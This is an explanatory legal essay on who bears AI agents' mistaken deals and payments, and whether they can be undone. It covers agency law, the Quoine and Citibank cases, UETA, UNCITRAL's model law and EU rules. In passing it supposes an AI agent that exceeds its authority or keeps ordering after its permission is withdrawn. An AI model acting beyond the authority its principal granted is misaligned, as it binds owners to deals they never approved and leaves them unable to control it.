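In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. *Actual authority* is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. *Apparent authority* comes from what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose a company's buyer has ordered timber from the same supplier every month for years. The company fires her on Monday without telling the supplier, and on Tuesday she orders another load in its name. She no longer has actual authority, but the supplier has good reason to think she does, so the company probably has to pay. Her apparent authority lasts until the supplier learns that she was fired or has reason to suspect it.

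If the same rule applied to software, an owner who withdrew an AI agent's authority could still be bound by its later deals with people who had not been told. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent lost its authority at noon, so its 11:50 order was authorized and binds the company. If a gateway had missed the update and let through another order at 12:05, the supplier could argue that the agent still appeared to have authority. The operator should therefore write to regular suppliers as soon as it revokes the agent's access.

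Courts developed this doctrine for human agents, and lawyers disagree about whether it fits software. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law says a computer program can't be an agent in this sense and is only a tool of the person using it. That view might not help the owner, because a court could treat whatever the tool did as the owner's own act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists among the open questions what happens when an AI agent exceeds its authority or acts in a way nobody could foresee.

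Two rulings address related questions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on the chatbot's wrong information about fares. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose AI screened job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was Workday, not its software. Neither case involved a program that kept making deals after its owner had withdrawn permission.

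### Trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on reversing deals between programs began with a password change. On April 13, 2017, Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program placed nearly all the standing offers that kept the market going, and it stopped placing new ones. By April 19 few offers to trade ether for bitcoin were left. The rest happened automatically, around midnight:

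1. The exchange's software misread the thin market as a sign that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether.
2. It bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.
3. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. When B2C2's program had too little data, it fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04.
4. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price it would have received about 12.

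Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four judges to one that Quoine had broken its contract.

The terms of the exchange, Quoine, described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied on a separate risk statement that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had put it on its website without telling customers that their terms had changed.

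Quoine also argued that the trades rested on a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price. A court can also set a contract aside if that side didn't know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably. Here, two programs made the contracts, and no person on either side knew about them until later.

The majority decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. Both programs were *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so each program only carried out choices its programmer had already made. The court asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the preset price, and whether he meant to profit from that. It considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place.

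The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm if data ran out, and that he hadn't known about Quoine's fault. At 6:15 the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed by then, so what he realized that morning was irrelevant. The majority added that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

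B2C2 was therefore entitled to the proceeds. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself because its price had risen so much, which left B2C2 with a claim for damages. Quoine's reversal took effect in its database, but Quoine still had to compensate B2C2.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and he believed any such trader would have concluded that something had gone badly wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He accepted that a court should protect third parties. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal, but nobody argued that those sales should prevent it. Quoine's software had also sold 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of a customer that owned about 13.5. Mance doubted that Quoine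 had even apparent authority to do that, but the parties hadn't argued the point.

The majority's main reason was certainty. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs without keeping a right to review the results, so the court saw no basis for letting them do so afterward. Mance's test would help the operator of a faulty agent when the error is glaring, such as a price 250 times too high. Like the exchanges' price thresholds, it would do little for an operator whose agent placed a wrong order at a fair price.

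The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because such an agent can respond differently to the same input and nobody has written a rule for each offer it makes. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for programs that could be said to have minds of their own. The majority would also consider what the person running a program learned before the contract was made, and this part of the ruling is easier to apply to such agents. If an operator warns a trading partner about a fault in the operator's agent, and the partner leaves its own program running to take advantage, the operator has grounds to challenge deals made after the warning, but the warning doesn't help with earlier ones.

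### Citibank's $894 million mistake

A mistaken payment is easier to reverse than a mistaken deal, as a case involving Citibank shows. The bank collected payments on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and passed them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. An employee had to tick three boxes in the payment software to keep $894 million of principal inside the bank, but he thought one was enough, as did the two people who checked his work. With only one box ticked, the software also sent the lenders the principal, using Citibank's own money, three years before the loan was due.

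Staff discovered the error the next morning and began sending recall notices that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten managers, acting for 126 other lenders, kept about $500 million, and Citibank sued them.

In New York, people who receive money by mistake must generally return it, unless they have relied on it so heavily that returning it would be unjust. In *Banque Worms* (1991), the state's highest court recognized an exception. A bank had sent nearly $2 million to repay a client's loan after the client had changed its instructions. The lender could keep the money because the debt was already due and the lender had no notice of the mistake. In 2021 a trial judge applied this exception to Citibank's payment and let the ten managers keep the money.

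The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, in *In re Citibank* (2022), overturned that decision for two reasons. Revlon's loan was not yet due, so the lenders had no right to the principal. They also had four warning signs:

- Citibank had given no advance notice of an early repayment, though the loan agreement required it.
- The lenders believed that Revlon was insolvent, by as much as $1.71 billion.
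- The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so Revlon could have bought much of it back far more cheaply.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors in order to avoid having to repay this loan early.

The court ruled against the managers even though they honestly believed the payment was real. It asked whether a prudent person who stood to lose money if the payment was a mistake would have checked. A call to Citibank would have settled the matter, but none of the ten had made one. Six of them hadn't noticed the extra money before the recall notice arrived. The court treated all ten alike because they all had access to the same warning signs.

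It also noted that New York courts had long applied this test to questions of authority. In *Claflin v. Lenheim* (1876), the issue was whether a seller had enough warning that a buyer lacked authority to buy for someone else. A supplier that receives a very odd order from an AI agent might face the same question.

Judge Park (2022), in a separate opinion in *In re Citibank*, agreed with the result but thought the court could have reached it without examining the warning signs. In Park's view, recipients can keep money sent by mistake only if they are already entitled to it. This explains much of the difference from the Singapore case, where B2C2's contracts entitled it to the bitcoin, because the lenders in *Citibank* were not yet entitled to repayment.

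In the following invented examples, a company's AI agent makes a mistake and a court applies rules like New York's:

| What the agent did | The other side's position | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $5,000 to a stranger | Has no claim to the money | Must return it, except perhaps what they spent in reasonable reliance on it |
| Paid a supplier's overdue invoice after a manager had said to wait | The company owed the money | Keeps it |
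| Ordered 5,000 chairs instead of 500 from a supplier that often gets such orders | Had no reason to suspect an error | The contract probably stands |
| Placed the same order after the company had warned the supplier about the agent | Knew the order was probably a mistake | The company can probably refuse the chairs |

A court order to return money is of little use if the recipient no longer has it. Within days of Citibank filing its lawsuits, the trial court barred the managers from moving the funds, and the money was still frozen when the appeal ended two years later. An operator with a large claim should ask for a similar order immediately.

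Companies can also settle the question in advance by contract. After the 2021 ruling, lenders and banks began adding "erroneous payment" clauses to loan agreements so that a bank could recover money it sent by mistake, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins' *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders Does Not Invoke Discharge for Value Exception*. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms on automated deals between businesses for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*). The London Metal Exchange could cancel its nickel trades because its members had accepted rules that allowed it, whereas Quoine's customers had never agreed to its cancellation clause.

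### Statutes on errors in automated contracts

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. It confirms that programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of it at the time. Section 10 covers errors. If the two sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that side can escape an error the procedure would have caught. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program can also cancel the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. To do so, the individual must:

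1. promptly tell the other party about the error on learning of it;
2. take reasonable steps to return whatever they received;
3. not have used it or benefited from it.

This covers completed transactions, so someone who typed 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page could undo the purchase after delivery. But the right belongs to the human customer, not to the owner of the faulty program. The section covers an error "made by the individual", whereas when an agent buys the wrong thing for its user, the error is the agent's. The ordinary law of mistake governs other cases. The rule about agreed procedures is more useful to an operator. A company could agree with a supplier that each side will confirm any order above a set size. If the company's agent sends an oversized order through that procedure and the supplier doesn't confirm it, the company may be able to cancel.

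The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written a newer text for countries to adopt, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. The UN Information Service (2024) announced it in July as a framework for automated contracts, including those that use AI and those between machines. The General Assembly approved it in December without a vote. The model law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, unlike the majority's reasoning in the Singapore case.

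Article 7 normally attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other side can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, since a court could consider how strange the deal was without asking what a programmer had in mind. A price 250 times too high would be a strong candidate for this exception, but the operator of an agent with known faults might struggle to show that another error of the same kind was unexpected.

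Article 8 could therefore deprive the other side of a deal that already exists. It has no rules for undoing what people have done because of the deal, such as reselling the goods. It also has no legal force until a country enacts it.

### Recall and corrective action under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses product safety terms. It defines a *recall* as any measure meant to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after organizations that use it have received it. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 would fit this definition. A *withdrawal* is any measure meant to keep a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. Neither definition covers actions the system has already taken.

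Article 20 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to hire people or assess their credit. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organizations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

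None of these duties covers effects the system has already had. If a faulty hiring system has rejected 2,000 applicants, the provider can comply with Article 20 by disabling the system and telling the employers. The article doesn't require anyone to reconsider the applications or tell the applicants. The Act does make the applicants easier to identify, because it requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. An employer that discovered the fault after a year might find the earliest logs gone.

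Article 20 is also not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, many agents that pay invoices or order supplies will fall outside the high-risk category.

### Compensation when reversal fails

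If the harm cannot be reversed, the injured person may still be able to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, expressly including software, that go on sale or into use after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they were not careless. In complex cases, a court can order them to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or its role in the damage if proving it would be excessively difficult. Blycha and colleagues note that a court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The court can also take a recall into account, so announcing one may strengthen customers' claims against the company.

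The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim, and a purely financial loss is not enough. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, though probably not if it can restore them free of charge from a backup. A company whose accounting agent has sent 400 payments to the wrong accounts has no claim, and neither does a person whose only loss is a loan that a faulty system refused. The directive therefore mostly doesn't cover the errors that agents are most likely to make in office work, and those affected have to rely on contracts, national law or insurance.

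The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, not at the businesses that use their agents. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether those businesses should also be liable without fault. Courts are also being asked to consider developers' duties. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had built and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

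### Disputes that never reach a court

Court rulings show which reversals survive a challenge, but not how often a reversal goes unchallenged, because no court rules when people return money on request. In the Citibank case, lenders returned more than 40% of the principal without a trial, and the public knows this only because other lenders refused. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five mistaken transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that became public between 2014 and 2022. Banks have little reason to publicize smaller errors that they corrected with a phone call.

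The amount at stake also affects who sues. B2C2 went to court over bitcoin worth millions of dollars. A customer who loses $31 when a shop's agent cancels an order probably won't sue, even if the shop had no right to cancel it. A company might therefore unlawfully reverse thousands of small transactions without any of the cases reaching court.
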